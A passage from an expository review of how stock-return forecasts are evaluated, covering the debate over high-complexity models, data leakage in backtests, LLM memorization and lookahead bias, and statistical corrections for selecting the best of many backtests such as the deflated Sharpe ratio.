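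Kelly and Malamud also emphasise implicit regularisation, the restraint that comes from the fitting method rather than from a chosen penalty. Ridgeless regression picks the smallest coefficients that fit the data, so adding features can make its forecasts more stable. With 11 features and 12 observations, only one set of coefficients fits best, so there is no smaller set to pick.

Their third argument is that a model trained on little data captures only part of any real relationship, so poor forecasts don't prove that returns are unpredictable. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) derives a lower bound on the true amount of predictability from a model's measured performance. The argument is a good answer to Guo and colleagues' suggestion that standard predictors lack forecasting power, since forecasts based on a weak but real relationship could also fail to beat the historical average. But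 it doesn't explain how a model could learn so much from 12 months of data.

The economist Daniel Buncic found that performance stopped rising with complexity if he averaged the forecasts from different random draws before measuring performance. According to Nagel, Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of many small models is itself a large model. For example, averaging 1,000 models with two features each produces a forecast that uses 2,000 features. They call this ensemble complexity.

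They also tested the model on artificial inputs that moved as slowly as the real ones, and its performance disappeared. These artificial inputs had constant volatility, which may explain the apparent contradiction with Nagel. He points out that constant volatility removes the mechanism that changes the size of the positions, so he preserved the changing volatility in his own experiment.

Kelly and Malamud defend leaving out the intercept by noting that the average monthly return, 0.7%, is close to zero. Guo and colleagues respond that the model was trained on returns divided by their recent volatility, and these scaled returns averaged 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5. Guo and colleagues have the better argument here, because a monthly forecast of the market has to account for its average growth.

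Finally, Kelly and Malamud object that Nagel designed his momentum rule after seeing what the large model did, so no investor would have used it as a benchmark at the time. This is a fair criticism of the comparison between the two strategies, but it doesn't apply to the experiments with artificial data or to the 12-month average that Guo and colleagues use, which was a standard forecast long before the dispute.

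In the original paper, Kelly and colleagues had already found that the model earned significant returns beyond a standard 12-month momentum strategy. Its three most important inputs, the previous month's market return and two measures of bond returns, were the ones that changed fastest. Removing the previous month's market return lowered the monthly R² by 1.9 percentage points. The importance of these inputs is the paper's best evidence that the model used more than the slow-moving ones, although fast-moving inputs also affect which past months look similar.

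### Relationships that change

Both the theory and the replies mostly assume that the relationship between inputs and returns is stable. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (Coqueret and Laguerre, 2026; first released in 2025) examines what happens when that relationship changes between training and use. In the paper's simplest formula for ridgeless regression, the error from the change is divided by the number of features per observation. At 1,000 features per observation, the change adds almost no error, but only because the model has learned about a thousandth of the old relationship. It also misses 99.9% of the new one.

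They repeated the market-timing test over 15-year periods, a plausible horizon for an investor. The strategy's average monthly return was about 4% over the full sample, but 0.5% in 1975–1989 and 7% in 2005–2019. The size of these returns depends on how the forecast is converted into a position, and they include gains from a rising market, so they don't contradict the weaker market-adjusted results after 1975. A different setting for the random features gave steadier results but pushed the average return towards zero.

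In *Is sophistication a panacea?* (October 2026), Laguerre examines when ridge regression on random features can beat a forecast of zero. This depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the strength of the predictable part of returns compared with the rest. A weaker signal requires a larger ridge penalty, and below a certain penalty the model does worse than the zero forecast however strong the signal is. If the predictive power is spread evenly over all the features, the model can never beat the zero forecast.

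A model needs a stronger signal when the relationship between its inputs and returns changes over time. If the signal is weaker in use than in training, adding random features worsens the resulting distortion. This contradicts the advice to use as many features as possible, which rests on a theory that assumes a constant signal.

However, Laguerre also found that portfolios with a penalty chosen to guard against a weaker signal did substantially better than a short-term reversal strategy, which bets against recent price movements. This shows that random features can be useful with enough shrinkage, but a comparison with momentum would be a better test of Nagel's objection.

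### Testing the rival explanations

The disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest, and concerns whether the profits in the 12-month test came from relationships the model had learned. Nagel accepts that a large, properly shrunken model will often beat a small model that omits useful predictors. Guo and colleagues accept that double descent is real and that machine learning may still help to forecast returns. Kelly and Malamud accept that the number of parameters differs from effective complexity.

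An informative test would keep Kelly and colleagues' original design, which has no intercept, but replace the inputs with blocks of the same variables from other periods. These blocks would move as slowly as the real inputs and have similar swings in volatility, but they wouldn't line up in time with the returns. If the large model had learned something from the inputs, it should do clearly better with the real ones. If it did equally well with both, Nagel's explanation would be hard to reject.

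Another test would use markets where returns have tended to reverse, because a momentum rule should lose money there, while a model that learns from its data should adapt. Kelly and colleagues report in their slides that larger models also did better in international shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, but in a market with momentum a model could succeed either by learning from its data or by acting as a momentum rule.

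Waiting for new data on one index would take too long. The t-statistic of an information ratio is roughly the ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years. The large model's information ratio is 0.10 after accounting for Nagel's momentum rule, so reaching a t-statistic of 2 would take about 400 years of data.

### Why panels of stocks are different

In *Complexity in Factor Pricing Models*, Didisheim, Ke and colleagues (2024) extend the theory from one index to thousands of stocks. They use random features of company characteristics to build factors, which are portfolios that hold more of some stocks and less of others. They find that models with more factors than training observations beat simpler ones by a large margin.

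Nagel's objection applies only partly here. With 12 months of data, the past observations most similar to a stock are probably its own recent ones, so the model may again resemble momentum. With 360 months, the model can compare the stock with many others that once had similar characteristics. Didisheim and colleagues' portfolios had substantially higher Sharpe ratios with the longer window, as one would expect if the model learns. In the index test, however, the 12-month window worked best.

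Using more stocks reduces the noise in some factors but doesn't lengthen the history, and each month supplies only one return per factor. Nagel therefore expects the length of the history to limit what any large model, including networks like those of Gu and colleagues, can learn from a panel.

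## Future information in the training or test data

A backtest can look successful because the model received information that nobody had when the forecast was due, a problem researchers call leakage. Smoothing the test prices, as described in an earlier section, is one cause. A small leak would do little harm in most fields, but a monthly R² of 0.5% counts as good for a stock forecast, so a leak that adds half a percentage point can make a model with no predictive power look good.

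### Leaks in ordinary data

Splitting days at random between training and test data is one of the easiest mistakes to make. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of days to training, 96% of the test days have at least one neighbouring day in the training data. The inputs often indicate roughly when a test day falls, for example if they include a slow-moving series such as the unemployment rate, so the network can place its forecast between the training prices on either side. If the price follows a random walk with typical daily moves of 50 points, the midpoint of the two neighbouring prices is typically off by only about 35 points.

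Rescaling prices can also leak future information into the training data. Networks train more easily on small numbers, so researchers often rescale prices to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose an index ranges from 2,000 to 4,500 in the training period and reaches 6,000 in the test period. If the researcher uses the lowest and highest prices of the whole sample, 4,500 becomes 0.625, and a network whose output can't exceed 1 can forecast prices up to 6,000. If the researcher uses only the training data, 4,500 becomes 1, and the same network can't forecast a higher price. Calculations that use the whole sample also explain the apparent success of the consumption measure that Welch and Goyal tested.

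Training labels can cover days after the training period ends. Suppose each label is the return over the next 20 trading days, the last training forecast is made on day 100, and the first test forecast is made on day 101. The training label covers days 101 to 120 and the test label covers days 102 to 121, so they share 19 days.

Company accounts can introduce future information into a backtest because they are published long after the period they describe. If a company's financial year ends in December and it publishes its accounts in March, a database may file the figures under December. A backtest can then buy the shares in January because of profits that weren't public until March. Gu and colleagues avoided this by delaying their use of accounting data, but a delay doesn't solve the problem of revisions. If a company reports earnings of $1.00 a share in March and corrects them to $0.60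 in November, a backtest that uses a database with only the corrected figure can avoid the shares months before the correction was made.

When a trading rule relies on news, a timing error of a few minutes can let future information into the test. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, used headlines from 2026 to test a simple rule that bought a stock for a day after the company beat forecasts or raised its outlook, and sold it short after the opposite. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines came out after the market had closed, so the simulated investor traded on them at a price set before they were published. When Wang used publication times and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

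The choice of companies can also bring future information into a sample. If 90 of 100 companies return 10% and the other ten go bankrupt, the average return is −1%, but a researcher who studies only the survivors will find 10%. Wang's benchmark uses 56 companies that are large today. An investor who held them in equal amounts would have had the following returns.

| Period | 56 stocks (%) | S&P 500 fund (%) |
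|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 40.1 | 17.2 |
| 2022 | −12.4 | −18.6 |
| January to November 2026 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

The advantage disappears in the most recent period, as one would expect if it came from hindsight, although equal weighting may explain some of the difference. A list like this can also make other results look better. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) found that returns after 14 of 88 combinations of news type and holding period seemed unusual when compared with the S&P 500 fund, but only four did when compared with the average of the 56 stocks, which is about what chance would produce.

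### Purging and embargo

Purging means removing training examples whose labels overlap the labels in the test period. In the example with 20-day returns, it removes days 82 to 100. Day 81 can stay because its label ends on day 101, when the first test forecast is due.

An embargo is useful when training data fall on both sides of the test period, as in cross-validation, where each block of history is used in turn as the test data. Suppose the test forecasts run from day 101 to day 200. The last test label ends on day 220, so purging also removes days 201 to 219 from the training data. Day 220 remains, but its inputs may include the return over the past 20 days, which is the label for day 200. An embargo weakens such links by removing more of the days after the test period from the training data. A walk-forward test doesn't need an embargo, because its training data always come before the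 test.

Purging and embargo can only fix leaks that come from examples being too close together in time.

| Leak | Do purging and embargo fix it? | Better remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping labels | Yes | – |
| Random split | Only by discarding nearly all the training data | Chronological split |
| Whole-sample scaling | No | Calculate the scale from training data only |
| Accounts used too early or after revision | No | A database that records what investors knew on each date |
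| News matched by calendar date | No | Publication times and the next available price |
| Only surviving companies | No | Lists from each date, including companies that later failed |

Researchers can also check a finished backtest for leaks. Wang's method replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones and reruns the backtest. If any of the model's inputs up to that day change, future information has leaked. The method found all 48 leaks Wang planted when the chosen days were those on which the agent made decisions. With days chosen at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data. The method can't detect survivorship bias, because both runs use the same list of companies, and it can't detect information a language model has memorized.

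### Language models that have read about the outcome

An LLM learns from text written up to a certain date, its training cutoff. A model with a 2023 cutoff was probably trained on text about the 2022 stock market, so asking it to forecast that year's prices may only test its memory.

One of the best-known early studies, Lopez-Lira and Tang's *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), avoided this problem by using headlines from October 2021 to December 2023, after the models' training data ended in September 2021. The study asked ChatGPT whether the headlines were good or bad for a company's shares. With GPT-4, buying after good news and selling short after bad news earned an average of 0.38% a day before costs, about three quarters of it from the short sales. A cost of 0.1% for each purchase and sale combined would have cut the total return from more than 650% to a little over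 150%.

The strategy's annual Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022 and 2.33 in 2023. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices may have begun to reflect news faster as more investors used LLMs. Luck may also explain part of the decline, because a Sharpe ratio based on three months of data has a standard error of about 2. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) lists the study as forthcoming in the *Journal of Financial Economics*.

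In Wang's newer benchmark, two LLM agents earned as much without headlines as with them. This doesn't contradict Lopez-Lira and Tang's result, because Wang's agents traded shares in large companies about once a week, while Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy traded daily and worked best with small companies.

A researcher who wants a longer test has to include years covered by the model's training text. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares soared in July 2020 after news of a loan to make drug ingredients. The training text probably included both the announcement and reports of the jump. A model that rates the announcement as good news may only be repeating those reports.

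Future information can leak into a model's predictions even when every input has the correct date. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) describes a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to that year might classify the article as optimistic, while one trained on text about the 2008 crash might classify it as negative.

### Probing recall of past prices

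The most direct test is to ask a model for past prices. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, for the closing level of the S&P 500 on dates from 1990 to February 2025.

| Information in the prompt | Error before cutoff (%) | Correct direction before (%) | Error after cutoff (%) | Correct direction after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date only | 0.61 | 80.6 | 16.87 | 45.7 |
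| Date and previous two closes | 0.50 | 80.8 | 0.64 | 54.4 |

When given only the date, GPT-4o was very accurate for dates before its training cutoff and far off for later ones. When it was given the previous two closing prices, its errors were similar in both periods, because a model that hasn't seen the answer in training can stay close to the latest price. Its accuracy in predicting the direction of the price change still differed between the two periods.

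GPT-4o recalled some stocks' prices more accurately than others. Its month-end prices for Meta were off by 0.37% on average, while those for Apple were off by 36%. But when the prompt included Apple's previous two month-end prices, the share of correct directions rose from 73% to 84%. Failing one recall test therefore doesn't prove that a model has no memory of the outcome, since it may recall more with a different prompt.

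Newer models have also memorized returns. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction.

### Telling the model to ignore later events

Some researchers tell the model to use only information from before a certain date. This instruction doesn't change the model's weights, which still reflect everything it learned from later text.

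Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones. For the few quarters after its training data ended, it was right only 40% of the time.

Even if the instruction had lowered the model's accuracy, the drop wouldn't have shown that the model was forecasting without later information, because it could have been imitating a less informed forecaster. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that researchers can't use such answers to determine what a model trained only on earlier text would have predicted. Training a model to "forget" later events has the same problem unless researchers can examine its internal workings and confirm that the knowledge is gone.

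### Hiding company names

In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) took headlines from January 2015 to September 2021, all within GPT-3.5's training period, and replaced the names of companies and their main products with "Blahblahblah". They then asked the model to rate the headlines. Hiding the names increased the profits from trading on its ratings, especially for large companies. It should have reduced them if the model had been relying on remembered returns.

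Glasserman and Lin attribute this to a "distraction effect", in which general knowledge about a company interferes with how a model interprets a headline. The news that Google will announce its results tomorrow is neutral, but a model whose training data shows that Google did well that year may classify it as good. After the training cutoff, the difference between the original and anonymized headlines was no longer statistically significant.

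However, the names were not always well hidden. One anonymized headline still mentions "Halo Infinite", a Microsoft game. The test shows that names did more harm than good overall, but it doesn't rule out that GPT-3.5 remembered some of the outcomes.

Longer texts are even harder to disguise. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening remarks of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. GPT-4o still identified the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call. For Apple, it also named the correct quarter and year 93% of the time. Anonymizing text is therefore a weak safeguard when the company is well known.

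### Comparing results before and after the cutoff

If a model does well only on events from before its training cutoff, it probably memorized the outcomes during training. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang tested for this with 598 earnings announcements from 2020, 2022 and 2026. Before each announcement, LLM agents had to decide whether to buy the company's shares, sell them short or do nothing.

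An agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, when shown company names, earned an average of 0.33% per announcement before the model's training cutoff and lost an average of 0.26% after it. With the names hidden, the agent earned only 0.01% before the cutoff. Names made little difference to agents based on three other models, so a model that has memorized an outcome doesn't necessarily trade on it.

Wang also gave GPT-5.6 Luna only the stock's ticker symbol and the dates. The model correctly predicted whether the share price would rise or fall for 59.2% of announcements before its cutoff, well above chance. The figure fell to 53.3% for announcements after the cutoff, but there were only 137 of these. The standard error of the difference is about five percentage points, so the drop alone is not statistically significant.

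Testing a model on data from after its training cutoff is the cleanest test for memory, but this period is often short and starts again with each new model. Lopez-Lira and colleagues advise researchers to make the later period the main test if it is long enough, rather than use it as a check on results from earlier years. Recording forecasts before the outcome, as live contests do, also prevents leakage but takes time. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used two decades of data, but Wang points out that the models had been trained on text about those years.

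A company's name can also help for legitimate reasons. When Wang's agents decided whether to buy shares that had just fallen on bad news, the benefit of seeing names didn't consistently shrink after the training cutoff. The name may be useful because it indicates what kind of company it is, even when the training data doesn't include what happened next.

### Models trained only on older text

*Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for economists, argues that researchers can manage leakage by choosing models and designing studies carefully. One option is to use a model trained only on text from before the test period. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, whose developers add one year of text at a time and save a version for each year. A researcher can use the version trained on text through 2014 to forecast returns in 2015. *DatedGPT*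 (2026) instead describes training a new model from scratch for each year, on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

These models depend on correctly dated text. A web page, for example, may keep its original date after someone edits it. *SciTBERT* (2026), a family of models for scientific text, therefore assigns each text the latest date on which it could have been written. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also learns only from text up to the chosen year.

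*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) checks for leaks by asking models who won American presidential elections. A version trained on text up to 1999 correctly named the winner in 1992 but none of the five later winners in the test. Another version gave "elect2019:" as the winner in 2020, which suggests that it hadn't learned the answer but also that it wasn't very capable.

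Date-limited models are small because developers have less old text to train on and need a separate model for each year. According to *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), the instruction-following versions of ChronoGPT and DatedGPT have 1.55 billion and 1.34 billion weights, respectively. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model that Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested, has about 45 times as many weights as ChronoGPT.

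Small models may still be good enough to rate news. *DatedGPT* compares date-limited models, which are trained only on text up to a set date, with versions also trained on later text, and builds portfolios from the ratings of both. PIT-4B is another family of date-limited models.

| Model | Sharpe ratio, date-limited | Sharpe ratio, with later text |
|---|---|---|
| PIT-4B | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| DatedGPT | 3.20 | 3.65 |
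| PIT-4B, fine-tuned | 0.86 | 1.46 |

Later text increased the Sharpe ratio by 4% for PIT-4B and 14% for DatedGPT, so most of their performance didn't depend on future information. The fine-tuned version's Sharpe ratio rose by 70%, but from a much lower base. ChronoGPT performed poorly and didn't show the same pattern.

Trading agents need more ability than headline raters because they have to combine information and make a series of decisions. In Wang's test of trading after bad news, Llama 3.2 3B, which is about twice the size of ChronoGPT, failed to complete 17% of its decisions, while the four larger models eventually completed all of theirs. Date-limited models are a good remedy for simple tasks such as rating headlines, but those as small as ChronoGPT are probably not capable enough to show how well a leading LLM could trade.

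### A Chinese market test with hidden identities

Hiding identities works better when a model sees only numbers. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had ten LLM agents trade the stocks of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to April 2026. The agents could look up prices, trading volumes and indicators calculated from them, but not news or company accounts. Labels such as "asset_0006" replaced the stocks' names, and day counts replaced the dates. Orders went through at the next day's opening price, with trading costs.

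To test the disguise, Zhu and colleagues asked ten LLMs to identify 200 combinations of stock and date from the same information. The best model's five guesses included the right stock 10.2% of the time. Five random picks from 300 companies would succeed 1.7% of the time, so some clues remained. But no model identified both the stock and the approximate date more than 1.5% of the time.

Hiding the stocks' names changed the agents' explanations more clearly than their returns. Zhu and colleagues studied one model, Step-3.5-Flash, most closely. With the names visible, its explanations used labels such as "liquor leader" and "defensive blue-chip", which could not have come from the price data. With the names hidden, they referred only to figures such as recent returns and volatility. The model's median return over periods of about two months was −2.11% with names and −1.83% without.

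Three other models did 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points better with company names over such periods. That would add up to six to eight points a year, so names may matter more for some models. The difference could come from general knowledge about the companies as well as from memorized share prices.

In the main test, with identities hidden, five of the ten agents had a higher median return than the index, which gained 36.9%. Qwen3.6-Plus did best, with 85.3%. Zhu and colleagues then separated each day's returns into three parts: the market's return, the effect of nine characteristics, including volatility and momentum, and the effect of choosing individual stocks. For example, if the market rises by 1% on a day when volatile stocks do especially well, a portfolio's extra volatility might add another 0.6 percentage points. If the portfolio rises by 1.4%, the choice of individual stocks has lowered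 its return by 0.2 points. Zhu and colleagues added up these daily results.

| Agent | Total (%) | Stock selection (%) | Market (%) | Characteristics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.3 | −0.7 | 41.8 | 29.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 53.3 | −4.7 | 42.5 | 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8 | 0.2 | 35.0 | 16.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 48.6 | −7.4 | 29.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.9 | −14.9 | 40.0 | 11.8 |
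| Step-3.5-Flash | 33.3 | −13.7 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4 | −38.5 | 38.3 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.6 | −43.0 | 38.5 | 23.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 5.1 | −61.9 | 39.5 | 27.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | 32.1 | 22.0 |

(The totals are averages over several runs and add up daily returns without compounding, so they differ from the median returns.)

After the adjustment, only Claude Opus 4.7 avoided a loss from stock selection, and its gain of 0.2% over more than two years is effectively zero. The agents made money from the characteristics of the stocks they held, but an investor could have bought similar stocks by following a simple rule. The four agents with the worst stock selection also traded the most. Each year they bought and sold shares worth between 73 and 101 times their portfolio, and the trading costs would be roughly 7% to 10% of the portfolio's value.

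Zhu and colleagues also tested 18 conventional forecasting models, trained on data up to 2022. Fourteen of them beat the index, including a transformer that returned 60.4% and an LSTM that returned 43.9%. But the study doesn't separate their returns into the same three parts, so these models may also have profited from the characteristics of their stocks rather than from good selection.

Wang found a similar pattern in the American market, using both named and anonymous tests. None of the 91 runs of six LLMs had a statistically significant return after adjustment for the market, company size, growth and momentum. In the median run, these four factors accounted for 78% of the return.

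## Choosing the best of many backtests

A backtest with no leakage can still mislead if it is the best of many. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes a fraud that works the same way. An adviser emails a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half that shares will rise next month and half that they will fall. Each month, the adviser drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and repeats the process with the rest. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row.

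Researchers can fool themselves in the same way. Suppose a researcher trains 20 networks and measures each one on an unseen test period. Each measurement is fair, but it reflects luck as well as skill, and the network with the best result has probably been luckier than most. This is how the best of 180 runs in the Sitaula–Opitz audit beat the persistence forecast. If the researcher then adjusts the winning network and tests it again on the same period, the researcher is using the test results to shape the design, and the test period becomes another validation period.

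### The sampling error of a Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio from a backtest is an estimate of a rule's true ratio. The standard error of an annual ratio is about 1/√years, so it is 0.45 after five years and 0.25 after 16. Switching from monthly to daily returns barely reduces the standard error.

As with the information ratio, the t-statistic is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years. A rule with a true ratio of 0.5 therefore takes about 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2 (0.5 × √16 = 2). Even then, the estimated t-statistic would fall below 2 about half the time by chance. An 80% chance of reaching 2 requires about 32 years. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that 99.9% confidence requires 43 years.

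Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, reports that a trend-following rule for 39 exchange-traded funds returned 55% over nine years, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.49. Its t-statistic is only 0.49 × √9 ≈ 1.5.

### The best of 1,000 rules with no skill

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 rules on five years of data, and every rule has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The estimates scatter around zero with a standard error of 0.447, and about 23 of them have a t-statistic above 2. Bailey and colleagues give a formula for the expected ratio of the best rule:

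expected best ≈ (1/√y) × [(1 − g) × Z(1 − 1/N) + g × Z(1 − 1/(eN))]

Here y is the number of years, N is the number of rules, g is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For 1,000 rules, the bracket is 0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.38 = 3.26, so the best rule's expected ratio is 3.26 × 0.447 = 1.46 over the five years tested and zero over the next five.

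| Rules tried | Expected best, in standard errors | Expected best ratio, 5 years of data | Years needed to lower it to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 14.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 23.7 |

Most of the inflation in the expected best ratio comes early. The first 45 rules raise it from zero to 1.00, while going from 1,000 rules to a million adds only 0.72.

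The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which they rarely are. Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched 8,800 monthly trading rules, which differed in their entry day, holding period, loss limit and direction. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that ignored the search gave less than a 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero. With 8,800 independent rules, the expected best would have been about 1.9, but a rule that buys on the 11th business day of the month holds almost the same positions as one that buys on the 12th. A ratio of 1.27 is about the expected best of 100 independent rules, although one random series is too little data to estimate that equivalent number precisely.

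Some researchers group similar trials and count the groups rather than the individual trials. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) reduces 2,304 trials to nine groups. This lowers the best result expected by chance from about 3.5 standard errors to 1.5, so whether a strategy looks better than chance can depend heavily on how the researcher groups the trials.

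### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turn the expected best into a test. In simplified form,

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ((observed ratio − expected best) / standard error),

where Φ converts the result into a probability. The full version also adjusts the standard error for returns that are lopsided or have frequent extreme values. A strategy that makes small, steady gains and occasionally suffers a huge loss, for example, has a less reliable ratio than its smooth record suggests.

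If the best of the 1,000 rules had a ratio of 2.0, the calculation would be (2.0 − 1.46) / 0.447 = 1.21, which gives a probability of 0.89. This is below the usual requirement of 0.95, and the rule would need a ratio of about 2.19 to meet it. A researcher who had tested only one rule, chosen in advance, would need a ratio of 0.74.

Gencay applied the test to an LLM agent based on GPT-4.1, an older model, which designed 100 strategies for trading large American stocks. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in 2017–2021, compared with 1.15 for holding the stocks in equal amounts. With 102 recorded trials, the best ratio expected by chance was 1.21, so the deflated ratio was Φ((1.69 − 1.21) / 0.447) = 0.86, and the strategy failed the test. In 2022–2025, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding the stocks.

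Researchers often calculate the test's expected best Sharpe ratio from how widely the trials' ratios vary, so including some terrible strategies in a search raises the threshold for all of them. Gencay's buy-and-hold portfolio scored 0.99 on its own and 0.45 when judged as part of the agent's search, although its returns were the same. The test also can't detect leakage. A strategy that Gencay deliberately gave the next day's returns had a Sharpe ratio of about 35 and a perfect score of 1.00.

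An investor may want to know how good the winning rule probably is, rather than whether it passes a test. *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (Pav, 2026) uses simulations to compare several ways to estimate this. Subtracting the expected best from the winner's ratio often gives too low an estimate if the rules differ in skill. James–Stein shrinkage, which moves the winner's ratio towards the average of all the rules, did best across many realistic settings.

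Suppose the 1,000 estimated Sharpe ratios average zero and have a variance of 0.30. With five years of data, luck accounts for a variance of 0.20, so only a third of the variation reflects skill. If the best ratio is 1.8, the shrinkage estimate of its true value is 1.8 / 3 = 0.6, whereas subtracting the best ratio expected from luck alone leaves 0.34. If the variance were only 0.20, luck could account for all of it, and the shrinkage estimate would be zero.

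### The probability of backtest overfitting

A second method tests whether choosing the rule with the best past results is useful. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014), Bailey and colleagues split the history into blocks, usually 16, and choose eight of them. They find the best rule in those eight and rank it against all the rules in the other eight. They repeat this for all 12,870 ways to choose the eight blocks. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these choices in which the best rule from the chosen blocks ranks in the bottom half on the other eight.

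If none of the rules has any skill, the probability is around 50%, because the past winner is no better than a random pick. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting anything above 5%. In one of their examples, the probability was 74%. Every winner had a positive Sharpe ratio in the blocks used to choose it, but about 78% lost money in the other blocks.

This method worked in one of Gencay's tests and failed in another. In the test with 39 funds, the probability was 80%, and the ratio of the agent's best strategy fell from 0.37 to −0.23. In the stock test, the probability was only 1%, but the best strategy's ratio still fell to 0.18. Most of the agent's other strategies lost money, so the best one could stay near the top of the ranking without being good. Someone could therefore lower the probability by adding losing rules to the comparison.

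### The reality check and its refinement

*Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, as a bootstrap test, which builds artificial histories by drawing from the real one. The researcher draws blocks of days at random, using the same days for every rule, and subtracts each rule's average advantage over a benchmark so that no rule has a true advantage. The best result in each artificial history shows how well the best rule can do by luck alone. The real winner passes if it beats 95% of these results. The test doesn't require an estimate of the number of independent trials.

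Two nearly identical rules do well or badly in the same artificial histories, so adding the second hardly raises the threshold the best rule must beat. But White's test treats a very poor rule as if it were as good as the benchmark, which can raise the threshold unnecessarily. Peter Hansen's 2005 refinement gives very poor rules less influence, which makes a good rule easier to detect.

### Higher thresholds for published findings

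Nobody has the daily returns of every rule that economists have tried. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, therefore propose that a new factor should have a t-statistic above 3.0 instead of the usual 2.0. A factor is a characteristic or pattern that is supposed to explain differences in stock returns, and researchers had published at least 316 of them by 2016, according to *The Factor Zoo and the Replication Crisis*. Under the stricter threshold, a rule with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need about 36 years of data instead of 16.

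This threshold is easy to apply, but it is too low for a large private search. With five years of data, a t-statistic of 3.0 corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 1.34, which is below the best ratio expected among 1,000 rules with no skill. The chance that at least one of these rules would pass is about 74%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the researcher would need to require a t-statistic of about 3.9.

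### Trials that nobody reports

These methods need a record of what the researcher tried, and two of them need the returns of every failed rule. Bailey and colleagues write that published backtests almost never give the number of trials. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether a Sharpe ratio of 1.46 came from a single trial or was the best of a thousand.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) is an exception. It kept a ledger of its trials, which contained 545 when the main strategies were evaluated, and the test lasted only 139 days. A strategy therefore had to beat a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, and none came close. The ledger later grew to 1,620 trials.

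*Auditing LLM Alpha-Factor Mining* (He, 2026) examined a project in which an LLM wrote formulas for ranking stocks. The project's published catalogue of 1,837 formulas left out those without a positive result on new data, so its perfect record was meaningless. The paper also analysed a separate pool of 1,047 formulas that included the failures. Of the 923 with enough data to score, 252 ranked stocks in the wrong order on average. Simple formulas with no training also got positive results, so the other 671 aren't evidence that the LLM had any skill.

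### Published patterns that replicate

Harvey and colleagues conclude that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, conclude almost the opposite. They find that most factors can be replicated, and that the factors fall into 13 themes and also work in a new dataset covering 93 countries. Alpha Architect's *Factors are global respectable and repeatable* gives their replication rate as 82%, compared with 35% in more pessimistic work.

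Part of the gap comes from the smallest companies. Systematically Biased's *Pockets of Replicability* describes a study in which 65% of 452 published patterns failed to reach even a t-statistic of 1.96. Many of the original papers gave a lot of weight to microcaps, which make up about 61% of stocks but only 3% of the market's value.

The statistical methods also differ. Jensen and colleagues use a Bayesian model, which estimates each factor partly from the results of the others, much like Pav's shrinkage. If ten ways of measuring whether a share is cheap all predict returns, each result makes the others more credible under this model, whereas a standard correction for multiple tests counts them as ten chances of a false positive.

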